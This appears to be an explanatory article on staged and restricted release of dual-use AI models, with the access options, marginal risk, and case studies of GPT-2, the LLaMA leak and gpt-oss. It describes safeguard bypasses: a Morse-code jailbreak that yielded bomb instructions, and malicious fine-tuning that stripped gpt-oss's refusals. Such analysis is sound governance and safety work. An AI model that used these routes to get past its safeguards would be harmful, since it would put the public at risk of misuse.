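# Staged and partial release of AI models with dangerous capabilities

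## The ways a developer can hold a capability back

After training a model, an AI developer has to decide who may use it and on what terms. For most models this is largely a commercial decision, but it becomes a safety decision when the model has a dual-use capability, meaning one that can be used for both harm and good. The standard example is finding flaws in software, because the software's owner can repair a flaw and a criminal can use it to break in. Instead of fully releasing or withholding such a model, the developer can restrict or stage its release. In a restricted release, only selected or verified users can use the model or one of its capabilities. In a staged release, the developer widens access or offers larger versions of the model in steps, with time between steps to observe the effects. OpenAI released the text generator GPT-2 this way in 2019, and developers returned to the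 practice in 2026 with models that can break into computer systems.

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run, alter and copy the model. Everyone else uses it through an interface that the developer controls, either a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes this as the difference between sharing software as information and lending it as a tool, and calls the lending structured access. Structured access requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the system, and controls on modification and reproduction, because use controls do little if users can remove them by retraining the model.

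### From open weights to internal use

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the publicised systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study and concentrates power less, but it gives the developer less control over misuse. The six levels are mostly based on the technical means of access. The restricted releases of 2026 differ more in who gets access and what the safeguards block, so this section classifies the options by those two factors, from most open to least.

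| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing by default | Only later versions | Nothing |
| General availability through an interface | Anyone who signs up or pays | Requests and answers | The model, its safeguards, the rules of use | One account, or the whole model |
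| General availability with some capabilities blocked | The same public | The same, plus attempts to get past the block | Where the block begins | The same, or one capability alone |
| Trusted access | Users who pass verification | Use by a known person or firm | Who qualifies, and which safeguards lift | The extra access, leaving ordinary access in place |
| Closed partner programme | Organisations the developer picks | Use by a short list of partners | The list and the terms | The programme, though not what partners have learnt |
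| Internal deployment only | The developer's staff and systems | All use, if it keeps logs | Everything | Everything, barring theft |

The largest step in the table is between open weights and everything else. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) includes developers' inability to rescind access or monitor use among the properties that set open models apart. A developer can stop offering the download, but users can keep their existing copies and pass them on. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access, which depends on the resources, technical skill and documentation a person needs to use a released component. It estimates that the graphics processors needed to run Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B cost at least about $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision. A smaller model trained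 to imitate DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1, however, runs on a personal computer. Cost therefore keeps some casual users from running the largest models, but it does not stop a state or a well-funded criminal group.

A developer that provides a model through an interface can later withdraw access. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers to comply with a US export-control directive, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026). No developer could have done that with published weights. Disabling a hosted model prevents future use, but it does not retrieve the answers people already have or any imitation trained on them.

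Blocking one capability inside a public model is difficult. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add misuse classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block or redirect the dangerous ones. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, lists several kinds, including content filters and probes that read the model's internal state. Dual-use requests are difficult for all of them because a defender and an attacker may type the same words. A strict block then keeps defenders from using the model, while a loose one lets attackers through. Users also find ways around blocks, known as jailbreaks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions whenever the request came in Morse code, a flaw researchers noticed only after its release.

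Under trusted access, a developer verifies users and then lifts some safeguards for them, because the wording of a request may not show whether its purpose is harmful. In its Daybreak programme, OpenAI considers a user's identity, intended use and risk before approving them for reduced refusals. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members need a government ID check and, from September 2026, a physical security key. Those without the key return to standard access. Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully see whether users share credentials or screens, but she still considers gating a useful barrier.

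A closed partner programme goes further by giving the general public no way to apply. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), had already set out the reasoning behind such programmes. It proposed "differential access", which means promoting access to low-risk cyber capabilities, managing access to medium-risk ones and denying access to the most dangerous by default, while favouring defenders at all three levels. It argues against a blanket ban because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use open models just behind the frontier, while defenders go without. A drawback of a short partner list is that the developer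 decides who deserves protection first. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would give that decision to regulators.

The last option is withholding, in which nobody outside the developer gets the model. The developer's own staff and systems may still use it, before an outside release or in place of one, which is called internal deployment. According to IAPS's *Scaling Securely*, frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before the public sees them. Outsiders may not know during that time that the model exists.

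In a staged release, a developer moves along this list, for example from partners to verified users to the public. It can step back at any point until it publishes the weights. The weights can also become public through a leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights later, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

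### The model, the capability and the information

A developer can withhold the model itself, a capability within it, or information about it. It may release a model publicly but block its hacking ability, or withhold a model but publish a long report about it. Solaiman divides the information into components that help outsiders analyse risk, such as evaluation results and descriptions of the training data, and components that help them replicate the model, such as training code and settings. Developers withhold the replication components because they fear both misuse and competitors, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive applies.

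Choosing which information to share is a poor way for a developer to allow good uses of a model while preventing bad ones. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the model's full capability. He argues more generally that no amount of "how to" knowledge is enough for the beneficial uses but too little for the harmful ones. Shared information also spreads to third parties, and the developer cannot take it back if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

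If outsiders cannot examine a model, they cannot check a developer's claim that it is dangerous. The developer can reduce this problem by giving different groups different kinds of access. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes sampling a model's answers, inspecting it, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) and modifying it. An auditor might be allowed to inspect a model that the public can only sample or cannot use at all.

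### How a capability comes to count as dangerous

Developers' safety policies define in advance the levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Developers and outside testers rely on three kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

Ability tests give the model fixed tasks and score the results. The tasks range from exam questions to the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. These tests can be repeated and used to compare models, but they measure what the model can do by itself, whereas most misuse involves a person.

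Uplift trials measure how much the model helps that person. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. The group with models was 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results in a physical laboratory were weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models helped novices start tasks and get further through the protocols, but did not raise the share who finished within the study period.

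In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model as an adversary would and follow up whatever works, so they find attacks that fixed tests miss. Their results are hard to compare because they depend heavily on who the experts were, how long they had and how much of the system they could inspect.

All three give a lower bound on ability. If the test is sound, a success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these prompts and tools, did not get it to. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one unchanged model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a similar observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research, that models which fail without tools often succeed in a better set-up. In Zhang's trial, the models working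 alone often beat the novices they were assisting, so the novices were not getting everything the models could do. If someone finds a better method after release, the developer of a hosted model can respond. With open weights, later tools and fine-tuning can make the published model more capable, and the developer can no longer do anything about it.

The laboratory trial illustrates why a lower bound on a model's ability is not a lower bound on harm. A model may pass every written test and still not help a novice get a working result.

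### Marginal risk

Releasing a dangerous capability may add little risk if people can already get it elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues found that, for most kinds of misuse of open models, existing studies had not measured marginal risk properly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers carry out 100 serious intrusions a year with existing tools. Releasing developer A's new model would raise the number to 140, a marginal risk of 40, so A holds it back. A rival, B, then releases a similar model, and the number rises to 135. Most of the attackers whom A's model would have helped now use B's. If A then released its model too, it would add only intrusions by attackers who find it easier to get or better at some particular job, and the number would rise from 135 to 142. A's marginal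 risk has fallen from 40 to 7, though its model hasn't changed. Total risk would have risen from 100 to 142, more than either release would have caused alone.

Some safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards or pauses because of what rivals do. The fall from 40 to 7 is the argument for such a clause. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list the conditions that must hold for A to weaken its safeguards without changing the risk of misuse. Attackers must know about B's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because attackers can do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. A also has to judge B's model and safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

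Small increases also add up. If five more developers each release a model that adds 7 intrusions, the total reaches 177, which is 77 above the original 100, even though no single release looks alarming. The measured increase therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum contrasts a static historical baseline with one that moves as new models appear. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also objects that published weights cannot be recalled. Suppose A publishes its weights because the marginal risk is only 7, and B later withdraws its hosted model. The total stays near 140 instead of returning to 100, because copies of A's model are still available.

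Marginal risk also differs from one attacker to the next. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long each group needs to find a substitute for a withheld model. At the paper's baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, sophisticated adversaries need 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43. A release after one year would newly equip about 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders, because the rest would already have substitutes. Low-skilled attackers, who rarely have substitutes, would gain almost the full capability. In this model, withholding works best against low-skilled attackers, and it can delay defenders longer than it delays sophisticated adversaries.

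Giving defenders the model first is meant to avoid that. The head start is the time between defenders' access to a capability and attackers' access to a comparable one. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* that defenders need it because an attacker only has to find a flaw and build an exploit, whereas a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. In their game model, the attacker keeps this advantage if both sides get the same AI at the same time, while early access for the defender alone reduces it. They calibrated the game model on estimates from a panel of language models, so its support for early access is theoretical. Commey sets a strict condition for an exclusive head start, which is that the chosen defenders must have their protection in place before the public release and before capable adversaries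 find a substitute. The developer controls only the release date.

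## GPT-2: release in four sizes, 2019

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a news story from its opening in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. AI laboratories at the time routinely published their trained models so that other researchers could build on them. But OpenAI published only a paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

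In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. Its evidence was thin by later standards and consisted mainly of samples of the model's writing. OpenAI had no capability threshold and had not yet measured how much the model would help a propagandist or a fraudster. About half of the model's attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects. OpenAI had also fine-tuned a version on Amazon reviews that could write a new review to match a chosen star rating. The benchmark scores in the announcement measured language skill and had no direct bearing on harm.

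OpenAI expected others to reproduce the model. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit who could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss what such systems might lead to. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. The February announcement gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions. OpenAI adopted staged release only in May, which MIT Technology Review describes as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

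| Version | Public release | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 14 February 2019 | 8% | The paper and the code for generating text |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 23% | About 250,000 sample texts per model and setting, from all four sizes, and part of the training data |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 50% | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
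| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text and a model card describing the model's limits |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and many accounts from 2019 use those figures. The full model's release date comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). The public waited just under nine months for the full model.

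### What OpenAI did between the steps

In May OpenAI listed the factors it had considered before releasing the 355M version. They included how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much work a human still had to do, how soon others were likely to publish an equivalent, signs of misuse, and demand for beneficial uses. OpenAI did not say how it weighted these factors or what finding would have stopped a release. Its main argument was that the 355M model was riskier than the 124M one, but many groups could already train something similar. This is an argument about marginal risk, although OpenAI did not use the term.

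OpenAI also began sharing the two larger versions with outside partners studying how society could prepare for such models. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether a detector could still recognise text from a version fine-tuned on a specialised dataset. OpenAI said the partners' findings, or malicious use of the 774M version, could still change its plan to release the full model.

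Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain first compared GPT-2's articles with real ones from the New York Times. In one group of readers, 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. To imitate a disinformation campaign, a person generated the samples and periodically picked some to show readers, so the result applies to a person and a model together. GPT-2's unselected output would probably have done worse. OpenAI said that this study and one on Grover, a similar model from another group, made it more cautious about releasing language models. It released the 774M version in the same announcement.

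A second Cornell survey compared the model sizes. Readers gave the 355M model's text an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774M model's 6.72 and the full 1.5B model's 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain from 774M to 1.5B as a reason to release the full model, but it was comparing that model with one it had itself released in August. The step from 355M to 774M had added 0.65 points, more than three times the 0.19 added by the last step. If credibility was the main danger, the August release had already made most of the measured increase public, and holding back only the largest model after that gave little protection.

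Detection research went less well. OpenAI built a detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages in the training data. It detected the full model's text at a rate of about 95%. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because people write most of the text on a platform, so even a small error rate produces many false accusations. On a platform with a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, a detector that misclassified 5% of each kind would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. More than four in five of its accusations would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag only 990 human posts.

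The detector's accuracy depended heavily on how the text had been sampled from the model. Larger models' output was harder to recognise, and fine-tuning a model lowered detection rates further. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgement and metadata about where a text came from and who posted it. It published the detector to help researchers, but acknowledged that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection.

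The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The models could then write propaganda for each position. Automated detectors had low accuracy on this output, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that this kind of misuse was possible, but not that it would help extremists more than writing propaganda themselves.

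OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions it had already released. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances of misuse. This is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies and had found in its own detection work that the output was hard to recognise. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The search also provided little evidence about the full model, which OpenAI had not yet released.

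### The replications

OpenAI's delay could work only while others were unable or unwilling to build the same model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, soon tried to do so. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) described training a full-size model with free computing time from a Google research programme, about 200 hours of his own work and €600 to €800. He had no earlier experience with this kind of model. He announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

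Leahy then changed his mind. With OpenAI's help he found that his model was much weaker than GPT-2, as he reported in an *Addendum*. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability, so lower is better. Leahy thought his model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, but still held it back because someone could use it as a shortcut to a stronger one. His case suggests that a replication with the same number of parameters may be far less capable than the original, so counting replications can overstate the number of equivalent models.

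Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Grover, a model that both wrote and detected fake news, in June 2019. Rowan Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that its largest version cost only $35,000 to train. They published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for it, partly following OpenAI's example.

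In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also knew that the chip maker Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's. None of these groups had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible".

OpenGPT-2 ended that restraint later the same month. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, adapted Grover's code and collected their own version of GPT-2's training data. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tested. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google supplied the computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights, arguing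 in *OpenGPT-2* that if two novices could do this, many interested parties could too, and that defenders needed such models to counter synthetic text.

Before OpenGPT-2 was released, a government or a well-funded group could have afforded to replicate GPT-2, but few ordinary spammers would have paid $50,000 and done the engineering. Afterward, they could download a comparable model for free. OpenAI's full model was still somewhat more convenient and perhaps better, but releasing it would now add much less risk. Other developers then published larger models, including Salesforce's 1.6-billion-parameter CTRL in September.

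OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had appeared since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". By then the wait was useful mainly as practice in staged release, and the last two months probably didn't prevent any misuse.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who work on language had reacted largely negatively within a day of the announcement. Some suspected that OpenAI was withholding the model to attract attention. François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, was among those who called the decision to withhold it a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat.

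OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 gave the critics some support. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, while the researcher Matt Gardner complained that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. Headlines then described an AI too dangerous to release. But OpenAI's position was that it did not know GPT-2 was dangerous and was not sure it was safe, and it was more concerned about text generators in general than about this one. None of this proves that publicity was the motive, but OpenAI had announced a new model and a general warning together, and most readers took away only the warning.

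Others complained that GPT-2 was too ordinary to justify the attention. IEEE Spectrum quotes the researcher Zachary Lipton, who found it remarkable how "unremarkable" the technology was. In reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* cited GPT-2's perplexity of 8.6 on LAMBADA, compared with 99 for the best earlier system and between 1 and 2 for people. The two sides were partly discussing different things, because GPT-2's design could be unremarkable, as a known method used at a larger scale, while its output was a large improvement, and the risk of misuse depends on the output.

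The most developed objection concerned harm to research. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on each other's published work, and that outsiders could not check a result without the model. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict access to the first kind, but he thought the best defence against the second was for everyone to know about it. People learnt to distrust photographs because Photoshop was everywhere. Public awareness works better against a single fake article than against spam or fake reviews, which can do harm through volume even when readers are sceptical. Zhang also accepted that a short delay might sometimes be sensible, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date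 if it believed GPT-2 was such a case, but OpenAI never set one.

Zellers added that researchers need the weights to work on defences, because the best detector of Grover's text was Grover itself. He thought an interface that allowed only limited queries would either fail to stop misuse or hold back research on defences. His own team had compromised by giving the largest model to applicants it had checked, but he was not satisfied with this because the checks took a lot of time and the team had written the rules by itself, so the next group might choose quite different ones.

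OpenAI responded to most of this criticism by arguing that GPT-2 mattered less than the practice it might establish. It expected later models to be more dangerous, and it wanted developers to have thought about publication before they had to decide about one. This argument addresses the complaint that GPT-2 was too weak to withhold, since it is safest to practice on a weak model. It does not address the complaint about publicity, and restricting a model that turns out to be harmless may lead people to take the developer's next warning less seriously.

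### The H5N1 influenza papers

The February announcement mentioned biotechnology as a field that had long debated what to publish. In the field's best-known case, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2011 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government planned to set up a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. The journals eventually published both papers in full.

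This plan failed because nobody could set up the sharing system in time. Someone would have had to decide which people in which countries qualified, hold the details securely, and stop recipients from passing them on. Export-control and freedom-of-information laws also got in the way. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that a redacted version would not work for these papers. They also thought the full results would help countries with H5N1 outbreaks watch for dangerous mutations. In March the advisory board reviewed revised papers, which made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May 2012 and *Science* in June.

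Limited sharing was easier for GPT-2 than for the influenza papers because OpenAI needed to share the model with only a handful of partners, which it could choose itself and hold to private contracts. It did not have to persuade anyone that a foreign health ministry deserved access before a foreign laboratory. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were also working models that people could use and study, whereas a redacted paper is no use to a scientist who needs the missing method. In both cases, it was difficult to hold back something that others already had or could make. Copies of the influenza papers had gone to reviewers and colleagues before the board saw them, and GPT-2's method was public from the first day.

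### What became of the precedent

Some developers followed OpenAI at first. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, to match the size others had released. OpenAI also joined a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body. These choices were voluntary, and OpenGPT-2 showed that one team could undo their effect.

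Staging by size did not last. In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API with a waiting list for access. It did not publish another language model's weights until gpt-oss in 2025. Giving weights only to approved researchers, as the Grover team had done, also proved unreliable. Meta restricted LLaMA's weights this way in 2023, and they leaked. By contrast, outside testing before release and public documents describing a model's limits became common practice among large developers.

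Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, looked back on the decision five years later, when he was at Anthropic. According to Willison's (2024) summary, Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading on financial markets, where someone can predict an event correctly and still lose money by getting the timing wrong. He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and was cautious about giving governments powers that they would not later give back. He still supported the 2019 recommendation that governments systematically monitor the capabilities of AI systems and their effects on society.

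By then the cost of training had fallen sharply. Willison puts the price of a GPT-2-class model at about $20, but his note from a week earlier shows that this was for the 124M version, which OpenAI had released on the first day, not the one it withheld. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, three of the seven people who signed the February 2019 announcement, had since helped found Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, this time because of what the model could do to computer systems.

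## Releasing weights: LLaMA in 2023 and gpt-oss in 2025

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its language models' weights private, while other developers, including Meta, published theirs. Developers cannot recall published weights, so they have to consider in advance how others might modify the model. Meta published little about this when it shared LLaMA with researchers in 2023. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of the model to be harmful to see how dangerous it could become.

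### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. LLaMA matched or beat much larger models such as GPT-3 on benchmarks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that restricted access to such models had held back research on their bias, toxicity and misinformation. Meta therefore let researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry apply for the weights. It decided on each application individually and used a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

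A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Copies spread through BitTorrent, a network whose users download files from one another. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak and said only that some people had tried to get around the approval process. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights, but these could not remove private copies.

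Meta had chosen who received the weights and limited their use through the licence, but nothing stopped a recipient from copying the file. In Shevlane's terms, Meta had use controls but no controls on reproduction. Stricter vetting would have helped only a little, because a single leak is enough to make the weights public. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), sharing them with 100 people would give a 63% chance of a leak, and sharing them with 500 would make one almost certain.

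Users soon adapted the model. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one user who ran the largest version on a single graphics processor and another who ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. A software engineer, who said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford presented *Alpaca*, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples and less than $600. In a preliminary evaluation, it behaved much like text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model. They later closed their public demo, partly because its content filters were inadequate, but they had published their code, so anyone with the LLaMA weights could repeat the work.

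US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak in June 2023 (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They said Meta should have expected it and appeared not to have assessed the risk in any meaningful way. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API instead. As an example of the danger, they said that LLaMA would write a message from someone posing as a son who needs money, and that ChatGPT refused to. But they had little evidence of actual harm, and they accepted that researchers can do things with full weights that a closed system makes difficult.

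Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no authorised access, while any malicious actor who looked for the leaked model could get it, so the remaining restriction mainly affected people who obeyed it.

### Llama 2

Meta (2023) released the next version, Llama 2, on 18 July, six weeks after the senators' letter. It no longer selected recipients, and it offered the weights free for research and commercial use. *Llama 2* (2023), the accompanying paper, argues that open release lets more people help make models safer and spares small businesses the cost of building their own. Meta also provided an acceptable use policy, a guide to responsible use and sample code for filtering requests and answers.

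The licence also protected Meta's business. Fortune (2023) reported that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and that nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other large language models.

Such terms are hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that these licences rely on copyright, which may not cover model weights. Companies will probably comply anyway because they fear legal trouble. A fraudster who runs the model on a private machine has less to fear because Meta cannot see what he does with it. With Llama 2, Meta replaced a weak control on access with terms that mostly restrain people who were unlikely to commit crimes with the model.

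### The delays to gpt-oss

In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, as Willison recorded. OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight model in June, but on 10 June Altman postponed it until later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. Business Today described growing pressure from rivals' open releases and said OpenAI aimed to outperform DeepSeek's R1.

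Altman announced the second delay, which was for safety, on 11 July, a week before the planned release. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted more time to test the model and review high-risk areas, and had set no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quoted Altman as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, with about 117 and 21 billion parameters.

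### Training the model for harm

Developers of open models had often estimated potential harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. Working at OpenAI, they used the company's own methods to imitate an attacker who had technical skill and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They called this malicious fine-tuning and applied it to the larger gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity.

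OpenAI's researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles solved by breaking into a practice system.

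They then compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1 |
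| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding web search, neither of which helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and it failed them mainly because it managed its time and tools badly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned version scored only 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned version would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker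 searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but the same number on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew by roughly halving several sets of biology data used in its initial training. But the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Because attackers could train away the refusals and the data reduction had made no clear difference, the case for release depended on the model not being capable enough to do severe harm.

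The experiment could still have underestimated what an attacker can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small, their tools were simple and they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. METR (2025), an evaluation group that reviewed the method, pointed out that OpenAI's definition of an attacker left out better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

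### The case for release

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended on whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The first question is about absolute risk and the second is about marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights.

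OpenAI answered no to the first question. The fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. But o3 was close to the threshold. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, the test of errors in published protocols. METR therefore asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders could check the scores but not whether they fell below the thresholds.

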